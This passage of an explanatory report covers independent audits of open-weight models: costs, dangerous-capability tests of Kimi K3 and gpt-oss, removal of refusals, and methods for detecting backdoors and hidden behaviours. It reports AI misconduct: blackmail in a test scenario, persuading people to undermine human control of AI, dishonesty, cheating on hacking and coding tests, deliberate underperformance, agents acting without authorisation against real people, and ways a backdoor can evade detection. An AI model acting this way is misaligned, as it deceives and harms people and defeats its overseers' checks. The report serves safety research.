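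At 200 input tokens and 500 output tokens per answer, 30,000 answers from K3 would cost $18 for input and $225 for output. But K3 always reasons before it answers, and does so at length by default, according to Hugging Face. If reasoning raised the output to 5,000 tokens per answer, the total would be about $2,270. Split among thirty volunteers, the audit would cost each of them $8 with the shorter answers or $76 with the longer ones. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a rented RTX 4090 could generate the 500-token answers in about four hours for less than $4, if it processed many prompts together and produced 1,000 tokens a second.

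Somebody then has to grade the answers. A person working at the pace of eBird's reviewers, 30 seconds per answer, would need 250 hours to grade 30,000. An AI grader is faster, but if it raised a false alarm on one answer in 1,000, it would wrongly flag 30 answers, alongside an average of three that did show the behaviour. People could manage to check that many. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million answers, the auditor would need three million short answers, which would cost about $24,000, and would have to check 3,000 false alarms.

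### Why random prompts will not find a trigger

Backdoor behaviour can be far rarer than one answer in a million. Suppose a particular sequence of tokens triggers the backdoor, and ten tokens of reply are enough to reveal it. K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. Trying each one once at K3's hosted price would cost about $25, so one person could find a single-token trigger. Trying every pair would cost about $4 million, and trying all 4.1 million billion sequences of three would cost about $650 billion.

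Packing many sequences into one long prompt would lower the cost, since each extra token completes a new three-token sequence, but the input alone would still cost about $12 billion. A million volunteers who each tried 1,000 different sequences a day would need 11,000 years to finish the list.

Real triggers may be easier to find than this if related prompts also set them off. In the contest's small practice model, the trigger was a request for pi to a certain number of decimal places, but saladino93 found that many other questions about pi also worked. An auditor who starts from likely subjects therefore has better odds than one who picks tokens at random. Even so, zxsimon's automated assistant sent varied prompts to the three large models and found nothing of interest. A practical search needs a clue from the activations, the weights or a comparison with another model to narrow the list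 of prompts to try.

### Test scores and token budgets

The computing power a capability test requires depends on how long the model may work on each task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 closed models on seven sets of tasks, with five attempts per task, though not every model took every test. It gave the models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow, let them submit repeated answers, and replaced the earlier parts of long attempts with summaries so that the models could continue. The gains from these changes may be larger or smaller for open-weight models.

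| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

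The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably. A test with a small budget can therefore miss much of the difference between old and new models.

Hacking tests were the most demanding. On a set of 71 tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. An attempt that used all 50 million tokens would cost at least $150 at K3's hosted price, unless the host discounted repeated input. Five attempts at each of the 71 tasks would cost about $53,000 if none ended early. At one million tokens per attempt, the same test would cost about $1,100, but the auditor would learn much less from failures about what the model can do.

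Splitting a budget into many short attempts doesn't always help. On Humanity's Last Exam, dividing the same total between ten attempts raised the chance of at least one correct answer from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it raised the chance by just three percentage points, and only when the total was close to ten million tokens. With smaller totals, one long attempt did better, and for some of the newest models it did better even at the limit. McFadyen and colleagues did not make this comparison for hacking, but hacking tasks also need many steps that build on each other. A volunteer group would probably do better if each member paid for one long attempt instead of several short ones.

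Evaluators with small budgets can still improve their tests by letting models submit more than one answer. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, models got 90% of the benefit of repeated submissions from the first three or four. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when evaluators told the model whether each answer was right, compared with 9 when they didn't. That feedback is realistic for tasks like hacking, where an attacker would also know whether an attempt had worked, but less so for open-ended advice.

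They can also measure whether their budget was large enough. If the auditor records how many tokens the model had used when it solved each task, one set of long attempts gives the score at every smaller budget too. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the remaining growth as

(score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2,

which is the number of points the score would gain from ten times as many tokens if it kept rising at the same rate. Suppose a model solves 37% of tasks within 500,000 tokens and 40% within a million. The result is about 10 points per tenfold increase, so the auditor should report 40% as a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below one point as weak growth.

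A low-budget test is also useful because it shows what someone with little money could get the model to do, though it can't show what a criminal group or a government could do with the same weights.

### Where an individual runs out of money

The example budget is $500 for an audit by one person, slightly more than saladino93 spent. The table uses the prices above and allows ten hours of rented hardware for work on activations and for fine-tuning. The upper figure for fine-tuning is for K3, assuming it needs two B300 servers.

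| Task | Cost | Where it leaves an individual's reach |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 answers | $4 for 7 billion parameters; $240 to $2,270 for K3 | Within reach even for K3 if the reasoning is short |
| Reading activations while the model writes | $9 for 7 billion; $27 for 35 billion; $420 for DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2.5; $840 for K3 | Between 1.1 and 2.8 trillion parameters |
| LoRA fine-tuning | $9 for 7 billion; $27 for 35 billion; $420 or more for DeepSeek-V3; $840 to $1,730 for K3 | At about 671 billion parameters |
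| Comparing the weights of two versions | Up to $160 a month to store two copies the size of K3 | At no current size, if the developer published both versions |
| 71 hacking tasks, five attempts each | $1,100 to $53,000 for K3 | Out of reach for K3; one task at a million tokens per attempt costs $15 |
| Trying every three-token trigger | At least $12 billion for K3 | Out of reach at every size |

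## Testing an open-weight model for dangerous capabilities

Independent researchers who can afford to run a model still have to decide what to test. They can't let a model help start an epidemic to see whether it succeeds, so they measure something safer and infer the potential for harm from the result. The value of a capability test depends on how sound that inference is, regardless of how much computing power the test uses.

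### From a harm to a score

A tester starts by choosing a harm and a proxy for it, meaning a safer task that needs some of the same skills. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied how dangerous someone could make OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Their biology proxies included finding the mistake in an ordinary laboratory procedure. For hacking, they used capture-the-flag challenges, where the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and recover hidden text, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that take many steps to attack. A model that can't find the mistake in an ordinary procedure is unlikely to be much help with a dangerous one, but a model could pass this test and still lack other things an attacker needs.

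The tester then gives the model the tools an attacker would have, such as a command line, security software and a web browser. These tools also make it easier for the model to cheat. Wallace and colleagues blocked every website they could find that published solutions to their challenges, and saw no cheating through the browser. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so someone has to read the transcripts as well as the scores.

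Next comes elicitation. The tester tries different instructions, turns the reasoning effort up, allows several attempts, and may fine-tune the model on similar tasks.

Grading is simple for a capture-the-flag challenge, because the model either recovers the hidden text or doesn't. A long answer about biology needs a marking guide written by experts, and usually an AI model to apply it. AI graders can miss things that a person would notice. In the audit of Kimi K3 described earlier, Agarwal read 100 of K3's replies and found that every one included a remark that K3 was being tested. One AI grader missed this in 7 of the replies and another in 27, apparently because they saw only the first part of each reply.

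A score of 40% means little without a comparison. Comparing it with other models' scores shows whether a release would add to what attackers can already download. Human experts' scores provide a more absolute standard. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on comparisons with other models, because a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

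### Failed attempts and refusals

A capability score is only a lower bound, because a better tester might get more out of the same model. AISI says its tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its methods to each one (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

The score also depends on how many times an attacker can fail. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. Hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention, but someone looking for flaws in a private copy of open-source software could fail as often as they liked.

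A model might even fail on purpose. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) considers testers who try to bring out dangerous abilities with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If the abilities still don't appear, the testers have a stronger case that the model lacks them. But a model that recognised the purpose of the training could avoid succeeding, so that the training had no successes to reinforce. K3 certainly recognises some tests. In 42 of the 100 replies that Agarwal read, it quoted the name of the published test, and in 53 it named Anthropic. This doesn't show that K3 held anything back. In one version of the audit, it recognised the blackmail scenario as a test 91% of the time and still resorted to blackmail in about a quarter of runs.

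Refusals are an even poorer guide to what an open-weight model can do. Before any retraining, gpt-oss scored 0% on a set of long questions about creating biological threats, because it refused to answer them. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it passed the experts' score of roughly 20%. The training against refusal cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Removing safeguards doesn't take a company's resources, either. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (Yong, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that less than $500 of computing was enough for that model.

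CAISI makes the same distinction in its assessment of Z.AI's GLM-5.2. The model seemed harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI notes that anyone hosting it can get around its safeguards. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set the threshold at which measured ability counts as too dangerous lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because users can improve an open-weight model after release. Refusal rates still matter to a school or a hospital that will run the model unchanged.

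Developers can also try to keep the ability out of the weights. In October 2026, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, and planned to publish the weights (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)). An outsider who tested K3.1 Pro only as released could not tell whether the ability was gone or just harder to bring out. Evidence from biology on whether this approach works is mixed. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its biology scores. AISI tested filtering the training data of open-weight protein models and found that it worked, but that fine-tuning could possibly undo it.

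### What two audits found in Kimi K3

Agarwal's audit and the government institutes' assessment were both meant to measure K3's hacking knowledge or skill, but they give very different impressions.

Agarwal tested K3 on two public sets of multiple-choice questions. On 1,273 questions testing biological knowledge that someone could misuse, K3 got 88.9% right, compared with 86.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 85.0% for GPT-4o, a much older model. On 2,000 questions about computer security, K3 got about 95%, the highest score of the models Agarwal tested. Such tests cost little and need no laboratory, but they measure only knowledge, and these two are now so easy that they no longer separate strong models from weaker ones.

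UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 practical tasks. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model must turn each flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for milestones along the way. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the final milestone, which is to run code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models reached it on about 20 of the 41 tasks. A reader who saw only the 95% might have overestimated K3's hacking ability.

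The institutes also ran K3 ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of the ten runs. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and provides the initial access. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are weak evidence of how K3 would perform against well-protected companies.

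K3 succeeded only once in ten attempts, so a smaller test could easily have missed the ability. If K3's true success rate is 10%, a group that could run only three attempts would see no success 73% of the time. Even with ten attempts, the rate remains very uncertain, because one success is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Agarwal also measured how K3 tends to behave, which the institutes did not, apart from noting that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. As with the blackmail scenario, the results changed enormously between Moonshot's own service and the unfiltered weights on another host:

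| Test | Moonshot's service | Other host |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty when the prompt gives a reason to lie | 94% | 51% |
| Attempts to persuade people to undermine human control of AI | 7% | 95% |
| Attempts to persuade people of plainly harmful things | 0% | 58% |

Here too, the host, the filter and the reasoning all differed between the two runs. Agarwal sensibly treats the results from Moonshot's service as a lower bound on bad behaviour, and doesn't treat the other set as an upper bound. A third run with reasoning on and no filter would have separated two of the three causes.

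A filter can also distort a test of knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Agarwal included for comparison, got 65.1% of the biology questions right when its provider didn't block them. The provider blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions, which lowered the model's overall score to 26.4%, about what someone would get by guessing between four answers.

Neither audit retrained K3 or measured whether it could help a person do harm. Agarwal asked single questions, gave K3 no tools, and left the settings at their defaults. Because of how K3 was hosted, the institutes ran only some of their hacking tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They did switch off the safeguards of the American models they compared it with. Agarwal describes all the audit's logs as public, but they omit K3's individual answers to the knowledge questions, so nobody can check those two scores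 question by question.

### What OpenAI's resources added

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the best example of what a developer can do that these audits could not. Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain a finished model but not build one from scratch. They used the same training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

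For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web and gave it public question sets, private ones of its own, and laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted mistakes. The model's scores rose substantially, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in procedures. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

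Training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking results. The team trained the model on 264 challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test, where any improvement was within the margin of error. On the cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Other methods, such as training on a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four percentage points. The researchers found from the transcripts that gpt-oss mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

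According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either area. "High" is OpenAI's threshold for extra precautions. The company also argued that release would add little to the risk, because another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most biology tests. The comparison was unequal because the researchers did not retrain the other open-weight models. But retraining would only have raised their scores, which strengthens OpenAI's argument.

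The study would be hard for outsiders to repeat. They have the weights and could raise the money, but they lack OpenAI's private training questions, its training software, and the version of o3 without refusals that OpenAI used as the comparison in biology. OpenAI judged that the work took too many resources for outside groups to duplicate, so it invited them to review its methods and results instead. Over several weeks, it showed them transcripts and details of the training and collected their recommendations. One reviewer, METR (2025), examined whether OpenAI could use the method to answer its question for biology, chemistry and hacking, but did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. METR's review is evidence that the approach was reasonable, but it is weaker support for the findings than an independent replication would be.

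| | Agarwal | UK AISI and CAISI | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 | gpt-oss-120b |
| Dangerous abilities | Knowledge of biology and hacking | Hacking | Biology and hacking |
| Hardest tasks | Multiple-choice questions | Browser attacks and a 32-step network attack | Troubleshooting laboratory procedures and attacking simulated networks |
| Retraining | None | None reported | Extensive |
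| Human comparison | None | An estimate of an expert's time | PhD biologists, but no hackers |
| Misaligned behaviour | Yes | No | No |

Outsiders have some advantages over the professional evaluators whom companies invite to test closed models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that these evaluators can often only send prompts and read replies. Two of them, including AISI, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone with downloaded weights has no such time limit, but still lacks the developer's own test results and details of how the developer tried to make the model safe.

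### Limits that money does not remove

Running existing tests can be cheap. AISI estimates that an attempt at The Last Ones, a test network, costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a volunteer group could pay for ten attempts with either model. Building such a network, however, takes people who know how to attack real networks.

In biology, the best test questions are often private. Some would be dangerous to publish, and a model may have seen any published question in training or be able to find it online. An outsider restricted to public questions therefore can't easily tell whether a model understands the subject or has seen the answers. For one of their tests, Wallace and colleagues had biologists write down procedures from their own work that nobody could find online. The biologists then described the result of doing a step wrongly, and the model had to identify the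 mistake.

That test also shows how much expert time good questions require. The biologists supplied more than 100 procedures, and 52 passed quality checks. Twelve other biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience then answered one question about each of those 52. OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, so the threshold depends on the score of the third- or fourth-best person. With only 52 questions, a model that scores 50% could have a true ability between about 36% and 64%. More experts and more questions would help, but a volunteer project can't recruit specialist virologists the way Galaxy Zoo recruited people to look at galaxies.

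Experts' answers are also becoming less useful as a standard for grading models. AISI reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions and at writing and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. When a model's answer differs from an expert's, the grader can no longer assume the expert is right.

None of these tests directly measures whether a beginner would get further with the model than without it, which is what most people want to know. OpenAI's definition of High capability in biology refers to this kind of help for novices, yet its study tested only models. A human-uplift trial would randomly give some novices the model and others only web search, then compare how well they completed a harmless laboratory task. If the true success rates were 20% with web search and 40% with the model, the trial would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80%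 chance of detecting the difference. Volunteers might well fill both groups, but someone would have to provide a laboratory, trained supervisors and ethical review.

Dangerous-capability tests can also get the tester into trouble, as Agarwal found when OpenAI revoked the key used for the audit. Hacking tests carry a more serious risk. During a routine evaluation at AISI, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI investigated and made its testing environment more secure. A volunteer whose agents did the same at home could face legal difficulty and would have nobody to call for help.

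Complete records help others check an audit but can be dangerous to publish. An independent researcher who brought out a model's full ability in biology would have a set of hazardous answers, the instructions that produced them, and perhaps a retrained model that gives more such answers. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in general terms and kept the retrained models private. That was probably right, but it means readers have to take more of the result on trust.

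### Vetted groups, private tests and proxies

One option is to let only vetted people see the hazardous material. Charnock and colleagues describe suitable safeguards from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, background checks, temporary accounts and logs of who opened which file. They had AI companies in mind, but anyone who holds a set of dangerous questions could use them too. A retired virologist or a university biologist could then join an audit without working for an AI lab. Vetting would not increase the number of virologists, and it would exclude anyone who wants to stay anonymous or can't pass the checks. A project that required these checks for all its work would become a small institute staffed by volunteers.

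Shared private test sets could let many more people take part. Because the weights are public, the organisation that holds the questions can download the model and run the test itself. Volunteers could develop better instructions and tools on harmless practice questions and submit them, and the organisation would report only the total score on the private ones. It would have to limit submissions, or volunteers could gradually tailor their methods to the hidden questions. It would also need its own hardware for the largest models, since a rented host would see every question. Secure enclaves, which hide data from the computer's owner during processing, may eventually help, but Charnock and colleagues think they need to become more efficient and less burdensome first.

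I don't think we should expect full transparency in testing for dangerous capabilities. A second party holding different questions would be a better check than publishing the first set.

Proxy tasks are the only one of these options that lets anyone take part and publish everything. They work best for hacking, because many skilled amateurs already enter capture-the-flag competitions, where Wallace and colleagues got their challenges, and grading a solution doesn't require an expert. Volunteers could write new challenges for each release so that the answers wouldn't be in any model's training data. In biology, a harmless proxy is much less like a working weapon, and without uplift trials nobody knows how well a high score on the proxy predicts real danger.

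Testing Moonshot's claim about K3.1 Pro would be a good first project. Once both sets of weights are public, volunteers can run ExploitBench on K3 and K3.1 Pro with the same tools, settings and number of attempts. Many weaknesses in their method would affect both models alike, so they could measure the difference between the models more accurately than either model's full ability. If K3.1 Pro did worse, a vetted group could then test whether retraining brought the ability back.

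## Methods for finding hidden behaviours

Someone testing whether Kimi K3.1 Pro can hack knows which ability to look for, but someone searching for a hidden behaviour may not know what the behaviour is or when it occurs. They then have to guess both or find a clue inside the model. Researchers develop search methods on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a hidden behaviour so they can check whether a method finds it.

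### Prompting with an investigator agent

The simplest way to search is to talk to the model and follow up anything odd. An investigator agent is an AI system that does this automatically. It only needs to be able to send prompts and read replies, and it doesn't need to be told which behaviour to expect.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such an agent succeeds. The researchers trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. Some versions learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described the model as behaving that way. Many of the models revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers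 trained them not to. The milder form of this training used only example replies that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the stricter form also penalised replies that did. Combining the two ways of teaching a behaviour with the two ways of training models to hide it produced four models per behaviour, or 56 in all.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 25,000 tokens per run and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model marked the run a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

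| What the agent had besides plain chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| One of these three without a helper model | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

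In text completion, the model continues raw text without the usual conversation format. Prefilling forces it to begin its reply with chosen words. The model can also write what a user might say next. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally, which the agent rarely discovered through plain chat. When the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with milder training. Researchers can always use these techniques on a downloaded copy, but a hosted chat service may not allow them.

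White-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, helped less. Among models with the milder training, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference on those that had learned from conversations. On models with the stricter training, they lowered success by almost four percentage points. One of these tools, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features that people can recognise. It helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 for plain chat. But the agent found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs using text completion with a helper, which doesn't read activations.

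The 58% success rate is a poor forecast for a real audit because success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group, and nobody knows which group a real hidden behaviour would resemble. A run also counts as successful even if it includes nine wrong guesses alongside the right one, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to check all ten.

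### Why a good tool may not help the agent

Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them alone but did not improve the agent's results. In two thirds of the runs where the plain text-completion tool was available, the agent never called it. When it could prefill the model's response, it often chose opening words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model fixed this by writing many varied inputs, running them all and returning the results.

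Other tools distracted the agent. After the agent read Petri's transcripts, it sent the model about a third as many prompts as usual, and in half of those runs it used the prompts to test ideas from the transcripts. Steering a model towards honesty, by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, often made the model report faults it didn't have.

The agent also misread good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. People might do better at this step. If a volunteer project published the tools' raw output, someone who knows programming competitions might recognise the pattern.

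Agents' results also depend on what their operators give them to read. In Petri, a tool used in an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, one model (the auditor) invents a scenario and plays the user and the software around the target model, and other models grade what the target does. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) scored target models from 1 to 10 on how often they cheated on impossible coding tasks. When the auditor was given a real codebase for inspiration, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of auditor and target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. Giving the auditor transcripts of the target's earlier tests raised the score for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1, but most of this rise also appeared when it got only the abstract of the paper that introduced those tests. Neither resource had a consistent effect on flattery or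 on compliance with harmful instructions.

Two volunteers could run Petri on identical weights and report very different rates of cheating because one of them had given the auditor an extra file. The record of an audit should include the auditor's instructions and files, and anyone comparing two models should keep these the same for both.

### Training a few parameters to bring a behaviour out

A model should learn a behaviour more easily if it already has it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turn this idea into a test:

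1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, without any trigger.
2. Fine-tune the model on them for about 100 steps, but let only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters change.
3. Have another model score how strongly the behaviour appears in replies to new prompts.
4. Repeat the training with all of the trainable parameters free to change.
5. Do the same with a control, which is either a model believed to lack the behaviour or a different behaviour that the model is believed to lack.

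The result is a ratio that they call recovered elicitability:

R = score after training a fraction p ÷ score after training everything.

If R is close to 1, training a small fraction of the parameters was enough to bring out nearly the whole behaviour. The size of the fraction matters because training too few parameters teaches the model nothing, while training all of them can teach the behaviour to any model.

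The researchers first made five model organisms from Qwen3-8B, each with a control that lacked the hidden behaviour. One organism normally warned users about dangers in their plans but stopped when told in its instructions that nobody would review its replies. The researchers could not distinguish the organisms from their controls using ten prompting attacks, with 100 replies from each model per attack. They could distinguish them by training 5% of the parameters, which brought out the behaviour more strongly in the organism than in its control in all five pairs.

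Another version of the test used no control models. Instead, every organism was trained on examples of all five behaviours. Four of the five organisms recovered their own behaviour almost fully and learned the other behaviours much less. The exception was the organism whose behaviour was leaving lists of tasks unfinished, which none of the organisms learned easily.

An auditor will rarely guess a hidden behaviour exactly, so the researchers then used examples that were merely related to it. For an AuditBench model sceptical about AI legislation, they wrote replies that dismissed internal safety checks and urged the rapid release of powerful models. The test still separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. However, the researchers had chosen models that already showed their hidden behaviour clearly.

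The method also worked on behaviours that nobody is known to have planted. A large automated search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the LoRA parameters trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two. The researchers' own test prompts had shown no sign of the false claims before training. This comparison may overstate how well the method works, because developers probably train models against angry outbursts and drug recommendations, which would make both harder to learn. A second model that lacks the behaviour would be a better control. The researchers had two such models when they tested Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, and the method separated Gemma from both.

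Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method can find only behaviours that someone thought to write examples of. It also doesn't reveal the trigger, so an auditor with a positive result knows roughly what the model does but not when it does it.

The hardware is affordable for the Gemma-sized models, on which each run took about an hour of GPU time. Testing one suspected behaviour and two controls at seven fractions would take 21 runs and cost about $110 at Runpod's price for an H200. Volunteers could easily share this work by each testing a different behaviour.

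### Matching a clean model's activations

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method for auditors who do not know what behaviour they are looking for. It requires the weights of the suspect model and of a second model, the anchor, that the auditor believes to be clean.

The auditor runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and records its activations. The next step is to fine-tune the anchor until it produces nearly the same activations on those prompts. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden part. The auditor then runs a larger and more varied set of prompts through both models and scores each prompt x by how far apart they are:

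score(x) = Σ ‖h(anchor, x) − h(suspect, x)‖, summed over the layers,

where h is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt. High-scoring prompts are the ones to investigate.

One test model had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts written by another AI model that had no information about any backdoor. The group about Harry Potter ranked first, although its prompts lacked the obsessive tone needed to trigger the backdoor. A group about obsession with another fictional series also stood out. An auditor who saw both groups could probably work out the trigger.

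The method ranked relevant groups well above chance for all eight backdoored models and for a Gemma 2 model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests. It also ranked the only relevant group first for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. These results are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers, which they say affected the coding result most.

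Results were much weaker for the two models that nobody had altered for research. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for political censorship in Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The signal was modest for Qwen, and none of the relevant groups reached the top ten for DeepSeek.

An attacker who knows about the method can try to evade it by keeping the backdoored model's activations close to the anchor's. When the researchers did this to the Harry Potter model, the backdoor worked at most 48% of the time, and they conclude that evasion ruins the backdoor. But some attackers would settle for that rate, and at 48% the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. The backdoor also went off on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, which might reveal it.

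The method is not expected to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because no ordinary prompt resembles such a string. The researchers tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A single rented H200 has enough memory to fully fine-tune an anchor with 7 billion parameters, but an anchor the size of Kimi K3 would need about 45 terabytes, the combined memory of 156 B300s.

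### Scanning for a planted trigger

A scanner from Microsoft specialises in finding triggers that are arbitrary strings. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) observed that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner needs only the suspect model's weights, without a clean model or fine-tuning, and works in four steps.

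The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write, repeating this with 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces some of its training examples, so the scanner looks for strings that recur in this text. It then places each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and checks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, assigns unusually high probability to its next words, and departs from its normal answer. Finally, it tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

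The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed phrase, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The researchers also found that two earlier scanners detected fewer backdoors than the papers introducing them had reported, which is a good reason for outsiders to repeat such tests.

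The scanner often succeeds without recovering the whole trigger. In one very small model, a single token from a longer trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could prevent partial triggers from working by training the model to respond only to the exact string.

The scanner is designed for fixed triggers, not those that depend on meaning or context. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on their own backdoor and found only weak signs that the model had memorised its training examples. The last step also needs a way to recognise bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one check for repeated phrases and another for insecure code. A subtler behaviour would need a new check.

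Hughes, Xing and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do. Their example is a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:", which reliably changes a model's behaviour just as a trigger would. Countless harmless phrases do the same, so a search for anything that changes the model's behaviour will produce many false alarms. Their general claim seems too strong, since the Microsoft scanner found most of its targets without knowing the attacker's aim. But someone does still have to decide whether an unusual response is malicious.

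Their experiments also show that trying every token, though inexpensive, can fail to identify a backdoor's trigger. They planted backdoors that switch off a model's refusals, then tried more than 12,000 strings on each model. The planted trigger usually worked well, but many other tokens did too, so the auditor could not tell which one the attacker had chosen. A standard method that builds a prompt step by step to produce a chosen behaviour never recovered the trigger. A more elaborate method, which measures how sharply each token disrupts the weights responsible for refusal, recovered it 42% of the time. The accompanying paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably finds the backdoor.

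Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, by starting from the known bad behaviour and working backwards through the model's activations. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Subtracting an earlier version

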